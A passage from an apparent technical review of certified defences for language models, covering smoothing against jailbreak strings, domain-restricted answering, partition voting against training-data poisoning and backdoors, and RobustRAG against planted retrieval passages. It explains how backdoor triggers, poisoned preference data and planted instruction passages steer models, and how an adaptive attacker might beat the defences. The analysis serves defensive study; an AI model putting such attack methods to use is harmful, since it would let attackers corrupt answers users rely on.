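In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked case, an operator wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time and accepts ε = 0.05. For the character-string attack on Llama 2, the fitted curve is 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which drops below 0.05 at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them the attacker's, and the system changes 24. The chance of changing at least six of the attacker's characters is about 97.8%, so α is at least 0.93. They recommend ten copies, which by the formula would succeed about 99.998% of the time, but two copies would meet the 95% target.

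A figure like 99.998% is suspect because the definition requires each attack string to fail at least 95% of the time after k changes, whereas the curve gives an average over many strings. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every string works one time in 20, or that one string in 20 works every time. In the second case, the vote does nothing against the strings that always work, and the defence fails on 5% of the attacks however many copies it makes. The curve's floor of 1.3% would fit a small group of prompts that don't depend on the exact characters.

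The new condition is more realistic than the old one and could give a useful estimate for a fixed collection of known attacks. But ε still comes from past attacks, and an attacker who knows the defence can search for strings with a higher ε. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume the attacker doesn't adapt to the random changes within a run. They tested only two models, each with 7 billion parameters, and warn that the curve may not apply to other models.

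Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, try to repair the damage that random changes do to the prompt. Their system disrupts each copy of the prompt, then cleans it up with an operation such as spelling correction, translation or paraphrase. The model responds to the cleaned copies, and the system answers or refuses according to the majority of those responses. When it answers, it uses the original prompt, so an ordinary user gets an answer to the question as typed.

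Their theorem gives a condition under which a vote among N copies succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is now the accepted chance of failure:

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N)).

With ten copies and ε = 0.05, α must be at least 0.89. The exact binomial formula gives a minimum of about 0.70, so the condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, although Lin and colleagues describe the bound as tight. With 100 copies, the α required by the condition falls to 0.62. It never falls below one half, because adding copies cannot make up for a defence that usually fails on a single copy.

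The theorem starts from a known α and doesn't show that any particular attack meets the condition. To fill this gap, Lin and colleagues assume that α rises by at least a fixed amount L for each unit of disruption, which amounts to assuming that disruption works. They call L a Lipschitz constant, although it sets a minimum rate of change and a Lipschitz constant sets a maximum. They then argue that cleaning up the text increases L, because it changes the prompt further. Cleanup might also reduce L, since correcting the spelling of an attack written in ordinary words could restore the attack.

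The August 2026 audit *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) found that attacks often don't meet the conditions that guarantees of this kind rely on.

### Keeping answers on topic

The guarantee from domain certification holds for any prompt and any attack. The system from Emde and colleagues checks the main model's answer against a guide model that never receives the prompt. The chance that the system returns an answer y of N tokens within T attempts is at most T · 2^(cN) · G(y), where G(y) is the guide model's probability for y and c sets how far the two models may differ.

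The bound works because the system rejects a text when the main model gives it a far higher probability than the guide model does. If an attacker's prompt makes the main model very likely to write an off-topic text, the system therefore rejects that text. The text can pass only if its probability under the main model stays low, in which case the main model is unlikely to write it at all.

The permitted gap grows with length because small differences multiply from token to token. In an example from Emde and colleagues, the main model gives each token a probability of 0.1. The guide model gives each token 0.05 if the text is on topic and 0.01 if it is off topic, so the ratio per token is 2 for on-topic text and 10 for off-topic text. Setting c = 2 allows a ratio of 4 per token, a threshold that accepts the on-topic text and rejects the off-topic text at any length.

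The guide model can be small and fairly poor at the task itself. For a medical question-answering system, Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as the main model and a guide with 184 million parameters, trained mostly on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. They also tested systems restricted to Shakespeare's plays and to computer science news. When they set c so that each system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts, at least 95% of the off-topic samples had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰.

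A stricter bound costs more good answers. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, the scores were:

| Largest bound for any off-topic text in the sample | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

The loss at 10⁻⁵ is fairly small, but this bound gives little protection. If attackers sent ten requests a second, a given off-topic text could still appear about eight or nine times a day. The once-a-year bound of about 10⁻⁹ is much closer to the bottom row.

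Emde and colleagues call these scores "certified", but they aren't certified accuracies in the sense used for RobustRAG. A question counts toward the score if the main model picks the right option in an ordinary test and the guide model, in a separate check, accepts the reference answer. Neither step involves an attacker. The certificate covers only the off-topic texts, and the score measures how much usefulness remains.

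The guide model judges an answer without the question, so it can accept an answer to an off-topic question. In an example from the paper, a tax adviser's chatbot could properly reply "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due. It could give the same reply to someone who asks how often to shower, because the answer on its own looks like tax advice. Emde and colleagues suggest training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer.

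On-topic errors are a bigger problem. "Take one tablet a day" and "Take ten tablets a day" are both medical advice in nearly the same words, so a small guide model may give them similar probabilities. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that their guide often can't tell a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning. They also acknowledge that the method can stop a model from answering on other subjects but probably isn't enough by itself to make the model behave well.

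Emde and colleagues' bound doesn't guarantee correctness, because it neither excludes wrong answers that are on topic nor ensures that the system gives a right one. A system that declined every request would satisfy it. Suppose an attacker plants all ten retrieved passages about the highest mountain. RobustRAG's proofs don't apply, because the attacker controls every partial answer. The bound still holds, so a chatbot restricted to geography would remain very unlikely to produce any given piece of tax advice. But the guide model would probably let through "Mount Fuji is the highest mountain", because it is an ordinary sentence about geography.

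## Guarantees against corrupted training data

An attacker who can't alter a prompt or plant a passage may still be able to alter the examples a model learns from. Much training text comes from the public web, and outside contractors often write the smaller sets of examples used later in training. A common aim is a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase the attacker chose. Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, so they usually don't reveal the backdoor.

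Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes on data that included documents teaching them to write gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked with 250 such documents at every size, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. A budget b that counts examples therefore describes this kind of attack better than a percentage does.

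Ghitu and Wicker (February 2026) extend Levine and Feizi's vote among separately trained models from labels to generated text. At each step, every model reads the prompt and the answer so far and votes for one next token. The system appends the winning token and repeats. RobustRAG's decoding method has the same structure, with passages in place of groups of training examples and summed probabilities in place of votes.

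One added or removed example can still change at most one vote at each token. The attacker corrupts the data once, before any prompt arrives, so the same models are corrupted for every token of every answer.

Training must also be reproducible, or a vote could change without any attack. Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each group before training and give each group a fixed random seed.

### Stability and validity

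Let D be the training data and B_b(D) the set of all datasets that an attacker can make from D with at most b changes. Let f be the system trained on D and f′ the system trained on some D′ in B_b(D). Token i of the answer to a prompt x is stable if

f′(x)[i] = f(x)[i] for every D′ in B_b(D).

Validity concerns a harmful phrase with tokens t₁, t₂, …, t_T. The system is valid at the phrase's ith token if

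f′(x + t₁…tᵢ₋₁)[1] ≠ tᵢ for every D′ in B_b(D).

Here the models read the prompt followed by the first i − 1 harmful tokens, as though the attacker had already forced them. The condition is that the attacker can't force the next harmful token. Ghitu and Wicker define the radius as the smallest number of changes that breaks a guarantee, so a radius of 4 means the guarantee holds for up to 3 changes.

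Suppose that 20 models vote on a token, with 12 votes for A, 5 for B, 2 for C and 1 for a harmful token H. The margin between A and B is 7, which is above 2b for b = 3 but not for b = 4. Making H win takes more changes, because H starts further behind:

| Votes changed | Attacker's choice | A | B | C | H | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 12 | 5 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 3 | Move A's votes to B | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 | A |
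| 4 | Move A's votes to B | 8 | 9 | 2 | 1 | B |
| 5 | Move A's votes to H | 7 | 5 | 2 | 6 | A |
| 6 | Move A's votes to H | 6 | 5 | 2 | 7 | H |

The radius is therefore 4 for stability and 6 for validity against H. An operator who accepts any answer that uses A, B or C gets protection against two more corrupted examples.

If several tokens are ahead of H, the attacker may have to take votes from more than one of them. Suppose A and B have 8 votes each, a third token has 3, and H has 1. Five changes can leave A with 6, B with 5 and H with 6, a tie that a cautious certificate counts as a loss. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), simulates the attack that needs the fewest changes. It moves votes to H from the leading token until that token is level with the second, then from both until they are level with the third, and so on until H catches up.

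### An error in the formula

The paper condenses this procedure into a closed formula. When only one token has to come down, the formula reduces to

radius = v + ⌊(v₁ − v + 1)/2⌋,

where v₁ is the leader's vote count and v is the harmful token's. For 12 votes against 1, it gives 1 + 6 = 7. The table shows that six changes are enough, so the printed formula certifies a budget of 6 that the attacker can beat.

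The 7 is the number of votes H has at the end of the attack, including the one it started with. Ghitu and Wicker use the same expression in their multi-turn certificate. They correctly describe it there as the level at which the vote counts meet, and then subtract H's original votes. Subtracting v here too would give the right radius, 6.

The error is largest when the harmful token H is already popular. If A leads H by 11 votes to 9, one change produces a tie, but the printed formula gives a radius of 10. If H has all 20 votes, the radius should be zero, but the formula gives 20. If H has no votes, the formula is correct.

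### From one token to a whole prefix

A certificate for one token is unsound on its own because it assumes that the earlier tokens stay the same. Suppose the clean answer is "Take one tablet daily", with whole words as tokens, and the four stability radii are 4, 2, 6 and 6. The radius of 6 for "tablet" comes from the models' votes on the word after "Take one". An attacker with two corrupted examples could change "one" to "ten". The models would then probably continue with "tablets", so two corrupted examples would have changed the third token even though its radius is 6.

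Certificates at every position remove this problem. Let r₁, …, r_L be the radii of the first L tokens, each calculated after the clean text before it, and suppose that b is smaller than all of them. The proof is by induction:

1. The attack doesn't change the prompt, so the uncorrupted models cast their clean votes for the first token. Since b < r₁, the first token stays the same.
2. Suppose that the first i − 1 tokens have stayed the same. The models then read exactly the text for which rᵢ was calculated, and since b < rᵢ, token i stays the same too.

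The first L tokens are therefore safe for any b below the smallest of their L radii. Here, one corrupted training example can't change any part of the answer. With a budget of 3, only "Take" is certain to remain, despite the high radii of the last two words. The attacker doesn't have to divide the budget among the tokens, since a corrupted model can vote differently at every token.

Ghitu and Wicker state the same rule, but their short proof shows that changing the weakest token would change the prefix, which gives only an upper limit on the prefix's radius. A certificate requires a lower limit, which the induction provides.

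### How many tokens of a harmful phrase must the proof block?

The paper also uses the smallest radius for harmful phrases, which is much too strict. An attacker who wants the model to write "mix bleach with ammonia" has to force all four words, so blocking any one of them is enough to stop the attack.

Suppose that the four validity radii are 2, 5, 0 and 8. The third is zero because "with" is the obvious word after "mix bleach", and even uncorrupted models would choose it. Taking the minimum gives a radius of zero for the whole phrase and certifies nothing. But an attacker with seven corrupted examples can get no further than "mix bleach with", because forcing "ammonia" takes eight. The largest of the four radii is therefore a valid lower bound on the cost of the whole phrase. (The true cost may be higher, since the eight models that suit the attacker at the last word may not include the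 ones needed earlier.)

For a fluent phrase, the minimum is often zero, because most phrases contain at least one predictable word. A positive minimum means the attacker can't force any token in the phrase, even after forcing all the tokens before it, which is a much stronger guarantee than the operator needs.

Both versions cover the phrase only at the position tested. A proof that the answer can't begin with "mix bleach with ammonia" doesn't rule out "For a stronger cleaner, mix bleach with ammonia", because the models vote differently after the first four words. If those words are certified as stable, a second check can start after them. If they aren't, the check has to be repeated for every opening the attacker could cause.

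### Voting on phrases

Token voting is slow with hundreds of models because every model must wait for the result of one vote before it can cast the next. In phrase-level voting, each model writes m tokens by itself, and the system counts identical phrases. The same certificates apply, with phrases in place of tokens.

As with whole answers, votes are split among more alternatives as phrases get longer. If each of 20 models independently picks the most popular token at each position 90% of the time, about 12 write the same five-token phrase, but only two or three write the same 20-token phrase.

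Splitting votes among different phrases can also help, because the minority's votes may split more than the majority's. Suppose 11 models begin their answers with "Everest" and nine with "Mount". The margin for the first token is two votes, too small for any certificate. If the 11 all write the same five-token phrase while the nine split evenly among three phrases, the margin between phrases is eight votes, and the result holds even if three training examples are corrupted. Ghitu and Wicker expect phrases of 5 to 20 tokens to be a reasonable compromise.

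In the paper's tests with five-token phrases, the guarantees became stronger later in the answer. The models tended to fall back on a standard refusal or stop, so the later phrases were nearly always the same. According to the paper, small groups of training examples make this more common. A high stability score can therefore come from models that have learned to write the same uninformative sentence.

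### Many prompts and one attack

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, noted that certifying predictions one at a time overestimates the attacker's power. Each certificate assumes that the attacker corrupted the models that are worst for that prediction, but a real attacker must choose one set of models to corrupt for all the predictions.

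In an example with two prompts, ten models each vote for a token. On the first prompt, models 1 to 5 vote for the right token, 6 to 8 for a wrong one, and 9 and 10 for a third. Corrupting one of the first five models can produce a tie, but corrupting any other cannot. On the second prompt the count is the same, but the five right votes come from models 6 to 10. An attacker who can corrupt only one model can therefore spoil either answer but not both. Certifying each prompt separately guarantees neither answer, while a collective certificate guarantees that at least one of the two will stay correct.

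Chen and colleagues find the largest number of predictions that any single attack can change and subtract it from the number of test cases. The exact calculation can take exponential time, so they also split the test cases into small batches and add up the worst result from each, which gives a lower but still valid figure.

Ghitu and Wicker apply this to conversations. In their example, a user who has received dangerous cleaning advice asks, "Are you sure?", and the attacker succeeds only by corrupting both replies. That is harder than corrupting one, so the guarantee is weaker than it looks. A user who acts on the first reply gets no benefit from an uncorrupted second one, and the certificate doesn't show which reply will be uncorrupted.

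The calculation also assumes the prompts are fixed in advance. In a conversation, the second prompt contains the first reply, which the attacker may have changed. The experiments avoid this problem by using batches of 100 separate prompts instead of conversations.

The printed version of the certificate has two mistakes. First, the program computes the largest share of prompts that the attacker can change, but the theorem gives this number as the share that stays unchanged. If the attacker can change 3 prompts out of 100, the theorem as printed guarantees that 3 stay unchanged, when the correct number is 97. Second, the program allows the attacker to use only models that already vote for the harmful token, but those are the only models the attacker can't use, as the accompanying proof correctly states.

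### Tool calls with 500 models

Ghitu and Wicker's larger experiment concerns AI agents that call outside software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 groups of 100. They then fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on each group using LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. An answer counted as accurate if it called the right tool, and every other valid call counted as harmful.

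| System | Accuracy | Median radius |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 40% | None |
| 500 models, last three layers tuned | 54% | 163 |
| 500 models, all layers tuned | 67% | 249 |

A radius of 249 is about 0.5% of the training data and almost the highest possible, since corrupting 250 of the 500 models is enough to overturn any vote. So for at least half of the test cases, nearly all 500 models must have chosen the same tool. Every other tool counts as harmful, so the attacker's easiest target is the runner-up, which makes validity here almost the same as stability.

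The radius applies to wrong predictions as well as correct ones. If half the cases have a radius of at least 249 and 67% of all cases are correct, as few as 17% might be correct and have a radius that large. The true share is presumably much larger, because models that agree are more likely to be right, but the two published figures don't establish this.

The guarantee also depends on the type of change. If examples are assigned to groups based on their content, altering one example counts as two changes, so a median radius of 249 protects against only 124 altered examples.

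All 500 models also start from the same pretrained model. The certificate covers only the 50,000 fine-tuning examples, so a backdoor from the pretraining data could be present in every model. Souly and colleagues carried out their 250-document attack during pretraining. Extending the certificate to that stage would require pretraining hundreds of models separately.

On one L40 graphics processor, a call to all 500 models took about 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Tuning only the last three layers made calls up to 5.9 times as fast, because the models can then share the computation in the earlier layers. Running all the models in parallel would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds but need far more hardware. Ghitu and Wicker say the 500 models can be trained and deployed in under two hours on a single processor.

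The number of corrupted examples a dataset can tolerate should grow with its size, because a larger dataset can be split into more groups of the same size. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit on this number, roughly proportional to N/n, where N is the size of the dataset and n is the minimum number of clean examples a learner needs to do the task well. If the conjecture is true, partition voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided it uses the most data-efficient learner. A task that takes 10,000 examples to learn would allow only five groups from the tool-call data, and a vote among five models can tolerate at most two corrupted examples.

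### Preference training with 20 models

The second experiment concerns preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of replies, one marked as better. Ghitu and Wicker divided a public dataset of these pairs into 20 groups and trained 20 versions each of OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B. With 20 models voting, the largest possible budget is 9, and under the basic rule only a unanimous vote is guaranteed to hold at that budget.

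They measured the average number of opening tokens that no attack within the budget could change. They also tried a run-off, in which the models first pick two leading tokens and then vote between them, so that votes for minor candidates are not lost.

| Model | Basic vote, b = 1 | Run-off, b = 1 | Basic vote, b = 9 | Run-off, b = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 6.14 | 8.09 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Gemma2-2B | 5.75 | 8.31 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
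| Qwen1.5-4B | 6.30 | 7.96 | 0.45 | 1.30 |

Protecting six to eight tokens, about the length of "I'm sorry, but I can't", is useful against an attacker who wants the reply to open with "Sure" instead of a refusal, but it leaves most of a normal answer unprotected. At b = 9, the basic vote protected the first token for only 46% of prompts with OLMo-1B and 10% with Gemma2-2B. The collective certificate extended the protected opening by about one token at b = 1 and made almost no difference at b = 9.

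Two details of the set-up make these numbers less certain. The models sampled tokens at a low temperature, which leaves a little randomness, and the proof holds only if the random draws are fixed in advance. The paper also describes the voting in two ways. In the main text, the models vote on each token in turn, but in the appendix, each model generates its reply once and the votes come from the stored replies. In the appendix's version, each position's certificate is sound by itself, because an uncorrupted model never takes the voted text as input, but the result could combine tokens from sentences that don't fit together.

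For validity, Ghitu and Wicker used the dataset's unsafe replies as the harmful phrases. The reported horizons are much longer, at 20 to 25 tokens for b = 1 and 8 to 9 for b = 9. If these were runs of consecutive blocked tokens, they would be hard to believe, because a language model that has read the first half of a fluent sentence often picks the actual next word without any attack, and that token then has a radius of zero.

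The paper's formula defines the horizon as the furthest position at which the attacker fails, which suggests another reading. A horizon of 20 would then mean that the model can't reproduce the first 20 tokens of one particular unsafe reply, although it might reproduce the first 19 or give the same advice in other words. The faulty radius formula could also have inflated the horizons, if the experiments used it as printed. Either way, the horizons aren't comparable with the stable openings in the table.

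The collective validity results have a more definite problem. The middle columns below give the reported share of prompts for which the attacker can't force the first harmful token at b = 9:

| Model | Prompts certified separately | Prompts certified collectively | Highest possible collective figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 54.8% | 99.0% | 87% |
| Gemma2-2B | 26.2% | 95.5% | 79% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 38.6% | 92.6% | 82% |

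The last column follows from the separate results. Among the prompts without a certificate, the hardest for the attacker has 18 votes for a harmless token and 2 for other harmless tokens. The attacker has to corrupt nine of the 18 and leave the other two models alone, which gives a 9 to 9 tie. Nine models chosen at random meet this condition 29% of the time (11/20 × 10/19), and every other uncertified prompt is easier to attack. A random choice therefore breaks at least 29% of the uncertified prompts on average, and the best choice does at least as well. For OLMo-1B, 45.2% of prompts are uncertified, so the attacker can break at least 13% of all prompts at once. (If ties count for the defender, the limits rise to about 93%, 89% and 91%, which are still below the reported figures.)

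The reported numbers could be right only if the two columns came from quite different prompts. More likely, they result from the reversed condition in the printed program, which leaves the attacker almost powerless and would produce scores close to 100%.

### Tests against an actual attack

Ghitu and Wicker also poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that the models would bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla, whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?" With OLMo-1B at a higher temperature, the attack worked 48.9% of the time on a single model trained on all the data and 5.7% of the time on the 20 models voting together. The vote lowered the success rate for all three models and all four subjects.

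The certificate can't explain this result, because poisoning 10% of the data puts corrupted examples in every group. One possible explanation is that voting suppresses any behavior that fewer than half of the models show at once. Another is that each of the 20 models may have trained on too few poisoned examples to learn the backdoor, since each had only a twentieth of them and a twentieth of the training steps. Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

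Published attacks on preference training usually far exceed a budget of nine corrupted examples. *SAFER* (2025) cites one that planted backdoors by poisoning 0.5% of the data and another that flipped 0.3% of the preference labels. In a set of 100,000 pairs, 0.3% is 300 flipped labels. A vote would need at least 601 models to withstand 300 flips, even if it were unanimous and each flip affected only one model.

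Restricting the attacker to label flips could make larger budgets practical. Levine and Feizi adapted their method for image classifiers so that every model learns from all the images without their labels, but uses labels only from its own group. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this version certified at least half of the test images against more than 300 flipped labels, compared with nine added or removed images for the general method. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes preference-training methods that allow for a set budget of label flips. A preference label records only which of two replies is better, so it could be safe to train every model on all the replies if the attacker can't change their text. That assumption fails when the same contractor writes and labels the replies.

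## What the certified scores show

RobustRAG is the only defence described so far with published scores for the certified correctness of free-text answers. In the latest version of their paper, Xiang and colleagues tested it on 100 multiple-choice and 100 short-answer questions about current events, 100 Natural Questions items and 50 requests for a biography. Google Search supplied ten passages per question, the model read each passage separately, and the attacker could add one passage. The two main models were Mistral-7B and Llama 2, both small models from 2023.

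| Task | Method | Mistral-7B, no attack | Mistral-7B, certified | Llama 2, no attack | Llama 2, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current events, multiple choice | Voting | 81 | 71 | 78 | 69 |
| Current events, short answer | Keywords | 71 | 38 | 64 | 34 |
| Current events, short answer | Token probabilities | 62 | 37 | 61 | 31 |
| Natural Questions | Keywords | 61 | 26 | 56 | 31 |
| Natural Questions | Token probabilities | 62 | 29 | 53 | 36 |
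| Biographies | Keywords | 64.8 | 46.6 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
| Biographies | Token probabilities, η = 1 | 71.2 | 45.6 (sampled) | 70.6 | 38.8 (sampled) |
| Biographies | Token probabilities, η = 4 | 63.4 | 51.2 | 62.4 | 41.6 |

The figures for questions are the percentage of answers marked correct by string match. For biographies, GPT-3.5 gave each text a score out of 100. The two sampled figures are estimated, not proven.

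On multiple choice, the certificates cover 88% of the questions that each model answers correctly without an attack. For short free-text answers, the figure is only 43% to 68%. When there is no attack, the defence lowers accuracy only slightly on short answers. Without the defence, Mistral-7B answered 69% of the short current-events questions correctly and Llama 2 answered 61%. The defence lowers scores more on biographies, by between 1 and 15 points, from undefended scores of 78.4 for Mistral-7B and 71.8 for Llama 2.

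The keyword scores for short answers may be too high, because the printed procedure does not account for new words that an attacker can add when fewer than five uncorrupted passages yield an answer. The stricter thresholds for biographies require only two answers from uncorrupted passages, so the problem should rarely matter there.

Each certificate is exact, but the share of questions that get one depends on which 100 questions the researchers drew. The 95% confidence interval is about 29% to 48% for a score of 38%, and about 62% to 79% for a score of 71%. Sampling error could therefore explain the one-point gap between keywords and token probabilities, but not the gap between multiple choice and short answers.

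For Mistral-7B with keywords on Natural Questions, the first version of the paper reported 54% without an attack and 47% certified, compared with 61% and 26% in the later version. The later version states a lower keyword threshold (α = 0.2 instead of 0.3), which would explain a change in this direction. Something else must have changed as well, perhaps the prompts, because the token-probability scores for short answers also changed although their settings did not, and one table in the later version gives the same 26% with α = 0.3.

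### Compared with a model that retrieves nothing

A certified defence should at least beat the same model answering from memory, because planted passages can't affect that baseline. Leaving out the sampled figures, the comparison is:

| Task | Mistral-7B, no retrieval | Mistral-7B, certified | Llama 2, no retrieval | Llama 2, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current events, multiple choice | 9 | 71 | 21 | 69 |
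| Current events, short answer | 8 | 37–38 | 2 | 31–34 |
| Natural Questions | 30 | 26–29 | 10 | 31–36 |
| Biographies | 59.4 | 46.6–51.2 | 19.6 | 41.6–46.4 |

RobustRAG does clearly better than answering from memory on current events. With Mistral-7B and keywords, at least 30 of the 100 short-answer questions have a certificate even though the model didn't answer them from memory. On Natural Questions, Mistral-7B's score from memory and its certified score differ by only four questions in 100, which is too few to show which is higher. On biographies, the certified scores are 8 to 13 points below the baseline.

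An operator using Mistral-7B for these two tasks who wanted only to maximise the guaranteed score could drop retrieval altogether, but that would cut ordinary accuracy on Natural Questions from 61% to 30%. Suppose that attackers target a fraction p of the questions and always achieve the worst case that the keyword certificate allows. RobustRAG's average accuracy is then 61 − 35p percent, which stays above 30% until attackers target about 89% of the questions. For biographies with η = 4, the same calculation gives a threshold of 33%.

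The biography comparison is also slightly unfair to RobustRAG, because its certified score is the lowest of several ratings from an imperfect judge, while the baseline has one rating per biography. If the ratings of equally good texts have a standard deviation of five points, the lowest of 20 will be about nine points below their average, which is as large as the gap between 59.4 and 51.2.

On the other hand, some of the baselines are probably too low. Random guessing on four-option multiple choice would score 25%, yet Mistral-7B scored 9% because its prompt told it to choose an option only if it had clear evidence. The prompts for the other tasks also invited the model to say "I don't know". GPT-3.5 scored only 12.6 on biographies without retrieval, far below Mistral-7B, more likely because it was cautious than because it lacked the knowledge.

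The same may be true of Llama 2's score of 19.6. RobustRAG's final keyword prompt for biographies doesn't include an option to decline, so some of Llama 2's apparent gain might come from knowledge it already had. A fairer baseline would use the same prompt with an empty keyword list.

### The gap between certified and measured accuracy

Xiang and colleagues also attacked the defended systems with one planted passage, which contained either an instruction to give a wrong answer or a false text written by GPT-4. The accuracies for Mistral-7B, in percent, were:

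| Questions | Method | Certified | Planted instruction | Planted false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current events, short answer | No defence | 0 | 5 | 16 |
| Current events, short answer | Keywords | 38 | 72 | 72 |
| Current events, short answer | Token probabilities | 37 | 57 | 56 |
| Natural Questions | No defence | 0 | 8 | 41 |
| Natural Questions | Keywords | 26 | 62 | 64 |
| Natural Questions | Token probabilities | 29 | 65 | 63 |

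With keywords on current events, the certified score is 38% and the measured score is 72%. If the 38 certificates are all sound, the true worst-case score is between the two. Both attacks failed on about 34 questions that have no certificate, and nobody knows whether a better attack would succeed on them.

Some of the gap is due to the proof, because both certification procedures can return 0 for a question that no attack could spoil.

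But the tested attacks were also weak. The tests simulated a strong attacker by repeating the attack text ten times within the planted passage. Repetition gains little against a defence that counts each keyword once per answer. An attacker who knew the defence would choose words that confuse the final model, such as a rival name that already appears in one genuine passage.

An attacker should have little trouble getting those words into one partial answer. The model writes that answer from the planted passage alone, and planted instructions made the undefended Mistral-7B give the attacker's answer to 66% of the current-events questions even with nine other passages in the prompt. So for the keyword method, the proof's assumption that the attacker fully controls one partial answer is probably close to the truth.

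The certification procedure could also help researchers design better attacks. For each question, it identifies the keyword list that leads to the worst answer, unless there are too many lists to try. A researcher could write a passage to produce that list and measure how often the answer goes wrong. This would show how much of the gap comes from the proof being too pessimistic and how much from untried attacks.

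Accuracy also misses some of the attacker's successes. In the keyword test on current events, Mistral-7B gave the attacker's chosen answer 15% of the time, although its accuracy was 72%, compared with 71% without an attack. Most of those successes must have been on questions the system would have got wrong anyway. Certified accuracy leaves out such questions too, but a reader may be worse off with the attacker's answer than with an ordinary mistake.

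The biography attacks are even weaker evidence. One was meant to insert a sentence calling the person "a good guy", and the other a false date of birth. Neither succeeded against RobustRAG with any of the models tested. But for biographies, the keyword method keeps only phrases of more than two words, so it would drop "good guy" even if every passage contained it.

### Passages, budgets and running time

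Certified and ordinary accuracy both rose as the number of retrieved passages increased from 2 to 20, with smaller gains above 10. The attacker controlled one passage throughout, so their share of the passages fell from half to a twentieth. An operator gets this benefit only if the added passages are no easier for the attacker to control than the original ones, and lower-ranked results may well be easier.

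With ten passages, certified accuracy on multiple choice was still above 50% when the attacker could add three. Free-text scores are harder to interpret when the attacker can add more passages. Under the default keyword thresholds, the proof can't cover two or more planted passages, so any keyword score in those cases is an estimate.

Larger groups of passages recover some ordinary accuracy. With token probabilities on current events, Mistral-7B scored seven points below the undefended system with one passage per group and matched it with three. But certified accuracy fell, as expected with only three uncorrupted groups left to outvote the attacker.

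The defence is cheap to run. On one A100 graphics processor, Mistral-7B took these average times per question, in seconds:

| Task | No defence | Token probabilities | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, one worked example in the prompt | 0.44 | 0.51 | 1.22 |
| Short answer, four worked examples | 0.46 | 1.32 | 1.68 |

Multiple-choice voting took 0.62 seconds, compared with 0.38 without a defence. The worked examples add a lot of time because every run must process them again. Xiang and colleagues suggest training the model so that it no longer needs them, or sharing the computation between runs. Even the slowest case takes less than four times as long as the undefended system, whereas they put the overhead of randomized smoothing for classifiers at more than 100 times.

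### Later tests and newer models

No one seems to have independently replicated the certified scores. *PRA-RAG* uses RobustRAG's keyword method on Mistral-7B as a baseline, but it compares accuracy and attack success under particular attacks, which can't confirm a certificate.

Shen and colleagues criticise RobustRAG more directly, saying that it loses accuracy when there is no attack and struggles with complex answers because both keywords and next-token probabilities discard information. The biography scores support this criticism, but the short-answer scores mostly don't. Three of these critics also co-wrote the RobustRAG paper, so their criticism is well informed but not independent.

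No one seems to have published a certified accuracy for free-text answers from a current frontier model. The closest results on newer models prove something other than answer accuracy or rely on testing. *PRA-RAG* reports low attack success with GPT-5-mini, but its proof bounds a distance between embeddings. Maloyan proves a bound for systems that make discrete decisions, such as judging models, and separately reports a test in which a committee of seven models cut an attack's success rate on such a judge from 73.8% to 19.3%.

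GPT-3.5 is the only commercial model in RobustRAG's evaluation. With keywords, it scored 37.8% on short current-events questions, 37.0% on Natural Questions and 24.0 on biographies. These scores are also estimates, because the model's output varies from run to run. The same would be true for any commercial service that can't guarantee identical output for identical input.

A newer model should make fewer mistakes when reading a passage, which would widen the margins. But it can't add passages that support the answer, and Shen and colleagues found few of those for questions about current events. With so few votes for the correct answer, one planted passage will remain a serious threat on many questions, however good the model is. A newer model would also raise the no-retrieval baseline on older questions, because it would answer more of them from memory, so a useful new evaluation would have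 to ask about events after the model's training data ends.

### Long answers without a certificate

Uncertified defences now do much better on long answers, at least in tests. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks individual sentences instead of whole passages. The system treats each retrieved sentence as a claim and uses a natural language inference model to find which claims from different passages support or contradict each other. It also searches for evidence against the most prominent claims. It then removes claims one at a time, as long as each removal makes the remaining set better supported or more consistent.

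If few contradictions remain and the claims come from enough different websites, the model writes its answer from the surviving claims. Otherwise it answers from memory.

To test the system, Eletter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite genuine passages so that each contained at least one factual error but otherwise stayed close to the original. Each question came with 20 passages, of which half or all were polluted in this way. The scores out of 100 reflect how many of an answer's claims a verifying model found to be supported, averaged over four sets of long-answer questions:

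| Model | No retrieval | No defence, half polluted | *MIRAGE*, half polluted | No defence, all polluted | *MIRAGE*, all polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.9 | 53.9 | 83.4 | 39.9 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.3 | 54.4 | 80.5 | 37.7 | 73.7 |
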